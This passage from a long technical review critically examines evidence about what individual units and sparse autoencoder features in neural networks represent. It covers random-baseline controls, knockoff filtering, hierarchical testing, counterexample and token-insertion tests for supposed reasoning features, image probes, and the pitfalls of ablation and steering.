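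Some units in the network trained on numbers did pass the stricter version of the test. But the network still depended on appearance, since its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot sizes varied by 50% more than in training.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) replicated the result for untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they randomly rearranged the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, and again found units tuned to number. In 2021, the same group reported that the responses of such units were enough to discriminate between numbers. They proposed that the tuning arises because some activations rise with number and others fall, so a unit that adds them can peak in between. For example, if one input is 0, 4 and 5 for 1, 10 and 30 dots, and another is 5, 4 and 0, their sum is 5, 8 and 5.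 The original researchers accepted the finding, and Nasr and Nieder (2021) cite it in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* as evidence that number units emerge even without training.

An untrained network has random weights, but it still computes a fixed function of the image, and that function can vary with number in every new set of images. The comparison with untrained networks shows that number selectivity does not require learning to recognise objects, but it does not mean the association is due to chance.

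Later work found an effect of training in groups of units. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that a trained AlexNet and an untrained network differ in how groups of units encode number in natural scenes. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, whose team includes Jang, compared the two kinds of network more closely:

| Measure in AlexNet | Untrained | Trained on objects |
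|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Selectivity index of these units | 0.569 | 0.948 |
| Accuracy at choosing the image with more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy at choosing the higher proportion of white dots when the other image has more white dots | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Training slightly reduced the share of number-selective units but sharpened their tuning, so the share, which started the dispute, is a poor measure of what training adds. The networks differed little on simple comparisons and more when proportion conflicted with count. The last two rows come from classifiers that read the whole layer, so they do not show whether any single unit separates the two quantities.

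### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Sparse autoencoders make searches even larger, because they produce more features than the network has neurons in a layer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether learned features beat features with random parts. They worked mainly with layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 features. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder assigns the feature a direction in the original activations. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

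- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions were random and training could not change them.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature were random, although training could adjust the activation threshold.
- In the soft-frozen version, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

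In the main results, the random baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

The soft-frozen version performed best overall, but it is far from random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any direction that training moves it towards, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did worse on several tests. One type of autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in activations when fully trained and 79% in the soft-frozen version, but only 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. Another type's editing scores fell from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.63.

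The test most like a search for a concept unit picks the single feature whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without a concept. It then measures how well that feature predicts the concept. At one setting, ordinary and frozen-decoder autoencoders both scored 0.70, while the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65 and guessing would score 0.50. The frozen decoder is a weak control here because its encoder still learns when to activate each feature. With the frozen encoder, which is a better control, the best of tens of thousands of nearly arbitrary features achieved three-quarters of the ordinary autoencoder's improvement over guessing.

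Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can inflate such scores, and describe their work as a criticism of current metrics, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders. For a claimed toxicity feature, researchers could run the same search on an equally large set of random features and report both scores. Shuffling the labels tests whether the association exceeds what a search finds when there is no relation, while using random features tests whether it exceeds what a search finds among arbitrary functions of the same activations, some of which do predict toxicity.

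### Knockoff copies of features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate by giving each feature an artificial competitor, called a knockoff. Knockoffs correlate with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no information about the label beyond what the originals provide. The study looked for sentiment features in the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews:

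1. From 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation. This step does not use the sentiment labels.
2. Estimate the covariances of these features and generate a knockoff of each from a matching normal distribution.
3. Fit one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 originals and knockoffs, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
4. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute coefficient of the original minus that of its knockoff.
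5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of features with large negative W values estimates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. Enkhbayar selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 features can have had a W of −0.158 or less.

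The guarantee is that, on average over repetitions, no more than 10% of selected features are false discoveries, meaning features that add no information about sentiment once the other 511 are known. The proportion among these 129 could be higher than 10%, contrary to what the paper suggests.

This guarantee holds only if swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all originals and knockoffs unchanged, which is doubtful for sparse features. The third-ranked feature was active on only 5.2% of inputs, whereas a normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the guarantee relies on a normal approximation. Researchers could test the approximation by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the real features and counting how often the procedure selects features outside that subset.

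Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry real information about sentiment and 75% do not. But a feature can miss the threshold because there is too little data or because a similar feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative W as misleading, although under the method's assumptions irrelevant features produce such values by chance. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences, so it probably overstates how well the features predict sentiment in new ones.

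### Hierarchical testing

If two units carry nearly the same information, neither adds much to the other, and a test that holds one fixed can miss both. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this by testing groups of units before single ones. It uses three separate samples, one to train the network, one to group its units and one to test them:

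1. In each layer, cluster the units into a tree according to how strongly their scores correlate. The top of the tree is the whole layer, and the ends of the branches are single units. A score can be a unit's activation or its relevance, which is its estimated contribution to a particular prediction.
2. Test whether the whole layer is related to the target that the network predicts.
3. If it is, test the two clusters below. Regress both the target and the cluster's scores on all other units in the layer, then test whether the residuals correlate. This extends partial correlation, with the rest of the layer as the control.
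4. Continue down each branch only as long as the tests are significant.

A cluster of |C| units in a layer of M units must be significant at the level α × |C| / M. In a layer of 32 units with α = 5%, the significance level is 5% for the whole layer, 1.25% for a cluster of eight and 0.16% for a single unit.

These levels limit the probability of any false positive in the tree to α. A false positive lower in the tree is possible only if the procedure has already wrongly accepted the highest irrelevant cluster on that branch. These highest irrelevant clusters do not overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M and their error probabilities to at most α. The argument works for any tree that researchers fix before seeing the test sample, but it requires valid p-values, so the regressions must predict the target and the scores well enough from the other units. The test can also miss relations that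 leave the residuals uncorrelated.

In simulations with 32 units that detect short DNA patterns, the family-wise error rate stayed close to the intended 5%. When irrelevant patterns tended to occur alongside relevant ones, the error rate of testing each unit without holding the others fixed approached 100%, even with a Bonferroni correction. When pairs of relevant patterns correlated at 0.9, the hierarchical method found a cluster within almost every pair at all sample sizes, but it needed at least 2,000 sequences to identify single units reliably.

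The paper then applies the method to a network that predicts DNA accessibility (how open a stretch of DNA is) in 12 types of zebrafish cell. The method used relevance scores to select 112 of the 352 units in five convolutional layers. Each layer had an error limit of 0.5%, so if the assumptions hold, the probability of any false positive across all five was at most 2.5%. Many selected units responded to patterns that match known binding sites of regulatory proteins. One first-layer unit linked to endoderm, for example, matched the binding pattern of GATA2, a protein with a known role there. The error limit covers only the selection of units, not these biological labels.

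### Why confounders survive these tests

Suppose a unit responds only to political topic and therefore correlates with toxicity at 0.42. With 400 comments, this is more than eight standard errors from zero, so the unit easily passes a Bonferroni correction for 147,456 tests. The correlation will also be about 0.42 in held-out comments from the same source. Ordinary shuffling does not reveal the confounding, because randomly reassigning the toxicity labels breaks their link with topic as well as with the unit. Of the checks above, only shuffling within each topic addresses the problem, and it does so only for topic as the researchers labelled it.

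Controlling for other units does not necessarily control for the confounder. In one of the DNA simulations, the network relied on four patterns that had no effect on the target but tended to occur with patterns that did. The network did not use the units for the effective patterns, so their relevance scores were zero and the analysis excluded them. With at least 2,000 sequences, the hierarchical method selected the units for the four ineffective patterns. These selections were correct by the method's own definition, because the selected units' relevance scores carried information about the target that no other score in the analysis provided.

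The number-selective units have the same weakness. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that density and area usually vary with number. Nasr and colleagues held both constant in one of their control sets, but the total length of the dots' edges still varied. If equal-sized circular dots cover a fixed total area, this length grows with the square root of their number, so 30 dots have about 5.5 times as much edge as one. A unit that responds to edges could therefore appear number-selective in that set, however many images the researchers used.

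## Testing a unit with counterexamples

A single pair of images can distinguish a number-selective unit from one that responds to edge length. One dot 30 millimetres wide has the same total edge length as 30 dots one millimetre wide, so a unit that tracks edge length should respond about equally to both. These images are counterexamples, inputs that separate the concept from the feature researchers suspect the unit tracks instead.

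### False positives and false negatives

Suppose researchers suspect that a "toxicity unit" responds to political topics. They can write civil comments about politics, which contain the correlate without the concept, and insults about someone's cooking, where the reverse is true. The unit gives a false positive if it activates on the civil comments and a false negative if it doesn't activate on the insults.

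| Civil political comments | Insults about cooking | What the unit probably follows |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Active | Toxicity |
| Active | Silent | Topic |
| Active | Active | Both, or something they share |
| Silent | Silent | The combination, or something else |

These comments fill two of the four cells of a crossed design, but researchers write counterexamples after seeing what a unit's strongest inputs have in common. They can therefore test a correlate as specific as a single phrase. Because they write these inputs to make the unit fail, the failure rate does not indicate how often the unit would fail on ordinary text.

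### Inserting a feature's top tokens

Ma and colleagues applied both tests to sparse autoencoder features that seemed to represent reasoning. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. It is active on text that contains reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It is not active on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

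The candidates were the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, since they came closest to meeting the first criterion. The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which contains worked solutions to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, or General Inquiry, a collection of reasoned answers on many subjects. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general writing. All texts were at most 64 tokens long, so the text from a long solution may include little more than its opening.

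The main experiments covered seven layers from three language models, each with both reasoning datasets, for a total of 14 configurations. In the six layers from Google's Gemma 3 models, 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates were the same for both datasets. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most candidates were still specific to one kind of reasoning text.

To test the second criterion, the researchers inserted tokens into the comparison texts:

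1. For each feature, they ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them in the reasoning texts. They also ranked sequences of two and three tokens.
2. They inserted a few of the top tokens or sequences into 500 comparison texts. They tried eight methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them or using them to replace random words.
3. They calculated Cohen's d between edited and unedited texts for each method and classified the feature by its largest d.

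The table pools the 1,400 candidates from the main experiments.

| Strongest response to inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The share with at least a small response ranged from 45% to 90% across these 14 configurations. Eight more configurations used other models or other ways of ranking features, and the range across all 22 was 43% to 96%.

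### How much the insertions prove

Chance alone rarely produces a response, even though each feature is classified by the best of eight methods. With 500 texts in each group, a feature unaffected by the insertions has less than a 1% probability of reaching a d of 0.2 with any of the methods.

A more serious problem is that the features may have responded to the editing itself. Ma and colleagues compare the methods in only one configuration, where placing tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of features. Any three stray words at the start of a text are odd, and a feature might respond to the oddity or to the position. Inserting random tokens in the same places would test this, but the study compares edited texts only with unedited ones. The results for the older Gemma 2 models are somewhat reassuring. Their average d was only 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.52 to 1.47 in the main experiments,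 so insertion does not strongly activate the candidates in every network.

A feature can also have a large d when the inserted tokens activate it only weakly. Suppose its activation is 1 on 40% of the edited texts, and 0 on the rest and on all unedited texts. Its d is 0.4 / 0.35, or about 1.15. If its activation on reasoning texts is 10, the inserted tokens produce at most a tenth of that.

Raw activations are available for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics texts. Insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, nearly the mean for reasoning texts (558). However, a minority of very large values dominates these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the median for reasoning texts (144).

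Activation on unedited texts also provides evidence that tokens influence the candidates. In each main configuration, between 30% and 78% of the candidates got more than half of their total activation on reasoning texts from 30 tokens. But this measure and the insertion test gave different results about where tokens matter most. In all seven layers, activation was more concentrated on a few tokens for General Inquiry than for mathematics, yet insertion had a larger average effect for mathematics in six of the seven.

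Common words may explain the mismatch. Some General Inquiry features respond to "I" or "to", which ordinary text already contains, so inserting another adds little. A feature that passes the insertion test may therefore still depend on particular words.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples of both kinds:

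1. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect.
2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts in different words.
3. The researchers measured the feature's activation on each. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation was below 5% of that maximum.
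4. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping once they had three counterexamples of each kind.
5. Gemini reviewed the results and decided whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

The researchers analysed up to 20 features per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. Gemini classified none as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. Another 126 analyses in the additional configurations also found none.

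Some counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was as active on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" as on complex planning. It was inactive on a paraphrase in which the task is to calculate how many stamps Lily has left after losing one of six. The feature seems to respond to the phrase "First, I need to".

Other counterexamples are less clear. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone working out whether their car tyres need air. Another feature was active on text that deliberates about which ethical concerns to consider, but the supposed paraphrase of that text only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. A feature that tracked deliberation should not activate on the paraphrase.

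Gemini described about half of the 20 features in the published examples in terms of first-person planning, which could itself be a concept. But several paraphrases set out a plan in impersonal language, for instance by calling a definition "the starting point", and the features did not activate on those either. So they seem to respond to a particular way of expressing plans.

The activations are objective measurements, but Gemini proposed the pattern, wrote the texts and gave the final verdict, which is a weakness of the method. The study reports no independent check that the texts lacked reasoning or that the paraphrases preserved it. Human raters who did not know the activations could check both.

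The procedure also allows many attempts, so a feature that fails on only 5% of paraphrases would still produce at least three false negatives about 46% of the time over ten rounds of five paraphrases. Most features failed far more easily, however. Of the 153 features for which the study reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two, which means that at least three of the first ten candidates of each kind had succeeded.

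### Why sparsity may favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that follow cues. One way to keep most of a sparse autoencoder's features inactive is to charge a penalty of λ for each unit of feature activation, on top of the squared error in reproducing the network's activations. The model then splits the network's response to reasoning text into two parts:

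response = a × cue + b × content

The cue, such as the word "wait", always points in the same direction. The content varies with the subject and the phrasing, so it is scattered at random over n other directions. In the best case, the autoencoder has a separate feature for every direction. Each feature's optimal activation is then the size of the signal in its direction minus λ/2, or zero if the signal is smaller than λ/2.

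The cue is concentrated in one direction and easily exceeds this threshold. The content has a typical size of b/√n in each direction, so when n is large, nearly all of it falls below the threshold and disappears. The table shows how much of each part's squared size remains for a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4.

| Number of content directions | Cue | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.2% |
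| 400 | 64% | Less than 0.001% |

According to the theorem, the surviving content shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A second theorem shows that autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features also lose most of the content when it is spread over enough directions.

This argument assumes that the content averages to zero in every direction, so the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If a network had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the autoencoder could preserve that direction as easily as the cue. The theorem explains how an autoencoder could lose reasoning that is spread over many directions, but experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning is spread out this way. Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified and use it only to motivate their tests.

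### Features that mix cues with reasoning

The experiments show that a high Cohen's d is poor evidence for a reasoning feature, at least when the comparison is between worked solutions and general text. Language models could still represent reasoning internally. The criteria would exclude a feature that responds strongly to reasoning and weakly to the word "therefore", even though it would track reasoning to some extent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such features may exist.

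They also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. A probe trained on the whole layer and applied to the same counterexamples would help to test this. If the probe classified the calculation about Lily's stamps as reasoning and the sentence about the table as something else, the layer would contain information that no single candidate isolates.

Because no feature passed, it is unclear whether a genuine reasoning feature would. Researchers could check by running the procedure on an artificial unit whose "activation" is a human rating of how much reasoning a text contains. If Gemini found counterexamples to this unit too, the problem would lie in Gemini's texts.

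The autoencoders may also have been too small, since most in the main experiments had 16,384 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers. They examined three hierarchies of broad and narrow concepts, including geography and species. At every level of each hierarchy, the autoencoders recovered concepts best with about 65,000 or 131,000 features. Some broad concepts became harder to find as the autoencoder grew, then easier again at larger sizes.

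A larger autoencoder might therefore contain a broad reasoning feature that a smaller one lacks. But the main experiments included an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained partly on reasoning texts, and none of the 40 features analysed in it passed the test either.

### The case for reasoning vocabulary

That larger autoencoder came from Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, who take a different view of cue words. They observed that reasoning models consistently use words associated with human reasoning. They hypothesised that these words correspond to specific moments of reasoning inside the model, and looked for features that activate selectively on the words. If they are right, a feature's response to "wait" could be a sign of reasoning.

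Token insertion tests part of this hypothesis. If a feature responds just as strongly to "wait" when the word is inserted into a text where nobody is reconsidering anything, its response does not depend on reconsideration already being under way. But reading "wait" might itself cause the model to start preparing for a correction, whatever came before. Activations alone can't distinguish a feature that takes part in this preparation from one that only detects the word, so researchers would also have to examine how the network uses the feature.

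Ma and colleagues used this autoencoder but chose their own candidates by Cohen's d. Inserted tokens activated 77% of the candidates from the mathematics texts and 59% of those from General Inquiry. The features that Galichin and colleagues selected would probably respond to inserted words too, because the method used to find them was similar to this test. Paraphrases would be a more informative test, especially if they replaced "wait" but kept the change of mind. Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism.

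### Image probes trained without the concept

Probes for images can make the same mistake. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this by training probes on correlates alone. They used ResNet50, an image network, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure would be:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. The direction it learns is called a concept activation vector.
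2. Apply this probe to other images without horses until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse".
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without horses. Its direction is a false-positive concept vector.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with horses and 100 without.

No horses appear in the second probe's training data. Averaged over all the objects, these probes were still 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They achieved about three-quarters of the ordinary probes' improvement over guessing. The two directions for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary directions for sinks and toilets.

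This is clear evidence that a probe can score well on a concept without having learned it from examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations, such as the one between horses and pasture. The comparison is weaker evidence for this second claim, because a horse probe's false positives may include cows, and the second probe could then learn about legs and fur as well as pasture. Some of the similarity between the directions also comes from the method itself, since the second probe learned from images selected using the first.

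The researchers therefore also tested the concept without its usual surroundings, replacing the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, little better than guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline were only 63% accurate on the original images, but their accuracy fell only to 59%.

No type of probe exceeded 61% on the edited images, so the editing may have made the objects harder to recognise. Researchers could measure how much of the drop comes from the editing by cutting out a horse and placing it on a different pasture. Like inserting random tokens into a text, this would keep the disruption without the change they want to test.

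## Changing the unit itself

Counterexamples show which inputs activate a unit, but that activation might not affect the rest of the network. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output. They either ablate the unit, usually by fixing it at zero or at its average over many inputs, or steer it by adding to its activation, sometimes beyond anything an ordinary input would produce.

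Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such methods, express the result as an indirect effect:

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the unit and m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular word. The first term comes from an ordinary run, in which the unit has its natural value z₁. For the second term, researchers set the unit to z₂ and let the rest of the network run as usual. A nonzero difference means the output for this input depends on the unit.

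### Why an effect does not identify the property

An intervention overrides the value the text gave the unit, so it tests only the computations after the unit. If a model refuses requests because of a unit, ablating it would reduce refusals whether the unit tracks toxicity or, in an example from Mueller and colleagues, the mention of a demographic group.

Comparing the effects on toxic and civil comments does not solve the problem. Take the earlier unit with an activation of 3 on political comments and 1 on all others, and suppose that later layers add half of its activation to a toxicity score. If researchers fix the unit at 1, the score falls by 1 on every political comment and stays the same on the rest. The average fall then depends on how many comments of each kind are political:

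| | Toxic comments | Civil comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original 400 comments | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Crossed set | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the original comments, ablating the unit has four times as much effect on toxic comments as on civil ones, but this difference disappears in the crossed set. The first result alone would seem to confirm that this is a toxicity unit, so interventions are just as vulnerable to confounded inputs as correlations are.

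Steering can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a unit only makes a language model more likely to write "wait". Raising its activation would add the word to the model's answers. Because each new word depends on the text before it, the model would then produce text that usually follows "wait", such as a check of the previous step. The answers would look more like careful reasoning, and might be more accurate, even though the unit represents only a word.

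*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looks for features that strongly influence the probability of "wait" in a reasoning model, then steers them to see how the reasoning changes. Some of these features may affect reasoning directly, but others may affect it only by changing how often the model writes "wait". Preventing the model from writing the word during steering would distinguish these two cases. Ma and colleagues warn that simple changes of wording can raise scores on reasoning tests. In their own small test, steering left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

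### Selective and consequential units

Here, a unit is selective if it tracks the concept as a distinct feature, and consequential if changing the unit alters behaviour that depends on the concept.

| | Consequential | Inconsequential |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | The unit tracks the concept, as far as the controls go, and the network uses it | The unit tracks the concept, but its use is unproven, because other units may hide its role |
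| Unselective | The output depends on the unit, which may track a correlate or serve many purposes | The result supports neither claim |

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports features that seem to be selective and to affect the model's output. It studies how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Each of ten sparse autoencoder features was most active when one particular name was the correct answer. Ablating a feature reduced the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67 logits, which roughly halves the odds of the correct name over the other name. Ablation had little effect on prompts with other names, but this is partly automatic, since removing a feature changes little where the feature is barely active. The paper concludes that the features contribute to the model's preference but are not necessary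 for it.

Other units are selective but have little effect on the network's output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examines 38 neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. It uses matched images to separate the distribution of pixel values from their spatial arrangement, and finds that the neurons respond to the distribution when the grain is fine. But restoring the neurons' activations did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

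Unselective units can matter a great deal, as the position-dependent neurons in Wilam's study apparently did.

Among units related to a concept, the most closely related may not have the largest effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a direction that a probe uses to distinguish true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Ablating the 16 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the direction changed it on 6.8%, compared with 0.7% for random features. Ablating 16 features chosen for both alignment and estimated influence on the output changed it on 12.1%. Selecting partly for influence gave this last set an advantage, but the comparison shows how much of the effect a search based on alignment alone can miss.

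### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation tests whether a trained network depends on a unit, but the network might have learned to do without such units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by discouraging selectivity during training. They studied image classifiers and measured how strongly each unit, here a channel, prefers one class of image:

selectivity index = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of these two averages)

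The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos added the mean index of all internal units to the training objective, so they could penalise or reward selectivity by changing one setting. They trained 20 networks at each value of that setting.

| Network and image collection | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
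|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5 times lower | Fell by 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, and at a strong setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Penalizing selectivity might have only moved it from individual units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty lowered this maximum too, although it stayed above the selectivity of individual units.

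These networks therefore did not need strongly class-selective units in their internal layers. But the penalty produces a different network, so the result does not imply that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. The index also measures preference for a single class, not for a concept that several classes share. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. A unit that responded equally to 100 animal classes and to nothing else would score only 0.34, about the average for an ordinary ResNet18, so a network could lose much of its class selectivity and still keep such a unit.

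Meta AI (2020) also describes a follow-up in which less selective networks coped better with blurred and noisy images but were more vulnerable to images manipulated to fool them.

Later work suggests that selectivity matters mainly at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 passes over its training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalising selectivity from the start reduced the final accuracy, but the same penalty from the second pass onwards had little effect. The researchers conclude that most class-selective units in the earlier layers of a trained network are left over from this first phase. A penalty that strong might disrupt the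 first pass whatever it penalised, so a different penalty of equal strength would be a useful control.

In the trained network, ablating random channels did more damage than ablating the most selective ones, except in the last group of layers. This comparison may be unfair, because a channel that responds to one class is probably less active overall, so zeroing it would change less. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) controls for this by comparing its chosen features with 20 random sets that are active about as often and as strongly. Ablating the chosen features lowered task accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the autoencoder.

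Larger networks still contain selective units. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with matching activation patterns in independently trained models of up to 30 billion parameters. These shared neurons became more selective as the models grew, but made up a smaller fraction of all neurons. In a typical fit, a model with ten times as many neurons had about four times as many shared ones. The researchers did not ablate the shared neurons, so their results don't show how much the models depend on them.

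### Why a small effect is weak evidence

If two units carry the same information and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both might greatly reduce the network's accuracy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same distinction and recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once. A large effect from that removal would support a claim about the direction, while the single unit would only be a sign that the distinction is present.

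The unit may also have been inactive during the test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features with the known features they are supposed to match. In a poorly trained autoencoder, ablating 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect because they never activated when the known feature was present on its own. One of them had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to its target, which would normally count as a successful match.

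A broad measure of the output can also hide an effect. Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work in which ablating class-selective units made a network worse at some classes and better at others, so overall accuracy barely changed.

Finally, other parts of the network can compensate for the change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation is already at work before anyone intervenes, although researchers have often described it as self-repair, in which backup components switch on after the damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Later components counteracted the core even in ordinary runs.

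For example, suppose a core neuron adds 3 to the score for the correct verdict, and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the core neuron adds. Ablating the core neuron removes both the 3 and the opposing 1, so the score falls by 2. This drop correctly measures how much the output depends on the core neuron, but it understates what the neuron itself contributes. If the later component cancelled more of that contribution, ablation might barely change the score.

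Ahmad and colleagues tested this account by changing the core's signal in steps. A backup that switches on should respond abruptly, whereas steady opposition should weaken in proportion to the signal. Each later component's contribution fitted the equation

contribution = own + γ × dose

where the dose is the strength of the core's signal, "own" is what the component contributes without that signal, and γ is negative if the component opposes the core. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

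This is good evidence for steady opposition in true-or-false judgments. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion that oppose the core may differ elsewhere. They also found the pattern in seven of ten attention heads on GPT-2's name task, but they do not rule out that some backups do switch on.

### Why a large effect can mislead

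Setting a unit to zero to remove its information may give the unit a value it never otherwise has. The rest of the network then receives activations that did not occur in training, and the output may change for that reason alone.

The dose scale makes this problem measurable. For a pair of matched statements, let m be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations and Δ the partner's activation minus the original one. Setting the neuron to a value v gives

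dose = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Then m is 5, Δ is −2, and the formula gives these doses for the true statement:

| Value of the neuron | Dose |
|---|---|
| 6, its natural value | 1 |
| 5, the midpoint | 0 |
| 4, its value on the false partner | −1 |
| 0, zero ablation | −5 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint removes the distinction between true and false. Zero ablation pushes the neuron past the midpoint five times as far as a false statement would, so it acts like extreme steering towards "false".

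Replacing a neuron's activation with its average is safer but not always neutral. If the neuron's average over all statements is 5, mean ablation gives this pair a dose of 0. For another pair with activations of 5.6 and 5.4, it gives a dose of −5, because the dose is relative to the small difference between the two activations. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. Another common method, replacing the activation with one from a random input, tends to leave the signal unchanged or reverse it, depending on whether that input is true or false.

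Replacing a unit's activation with its activation on a matched text keeps the unit within its natural range. But the unit's value then comes from one text and the rest of the network's activations from another, and this combination may never occur naturally. A large effect is more convincing if it grows smoothly across natural values than if it appears only when the unit is set to zero.

### Freiesleben's challenge

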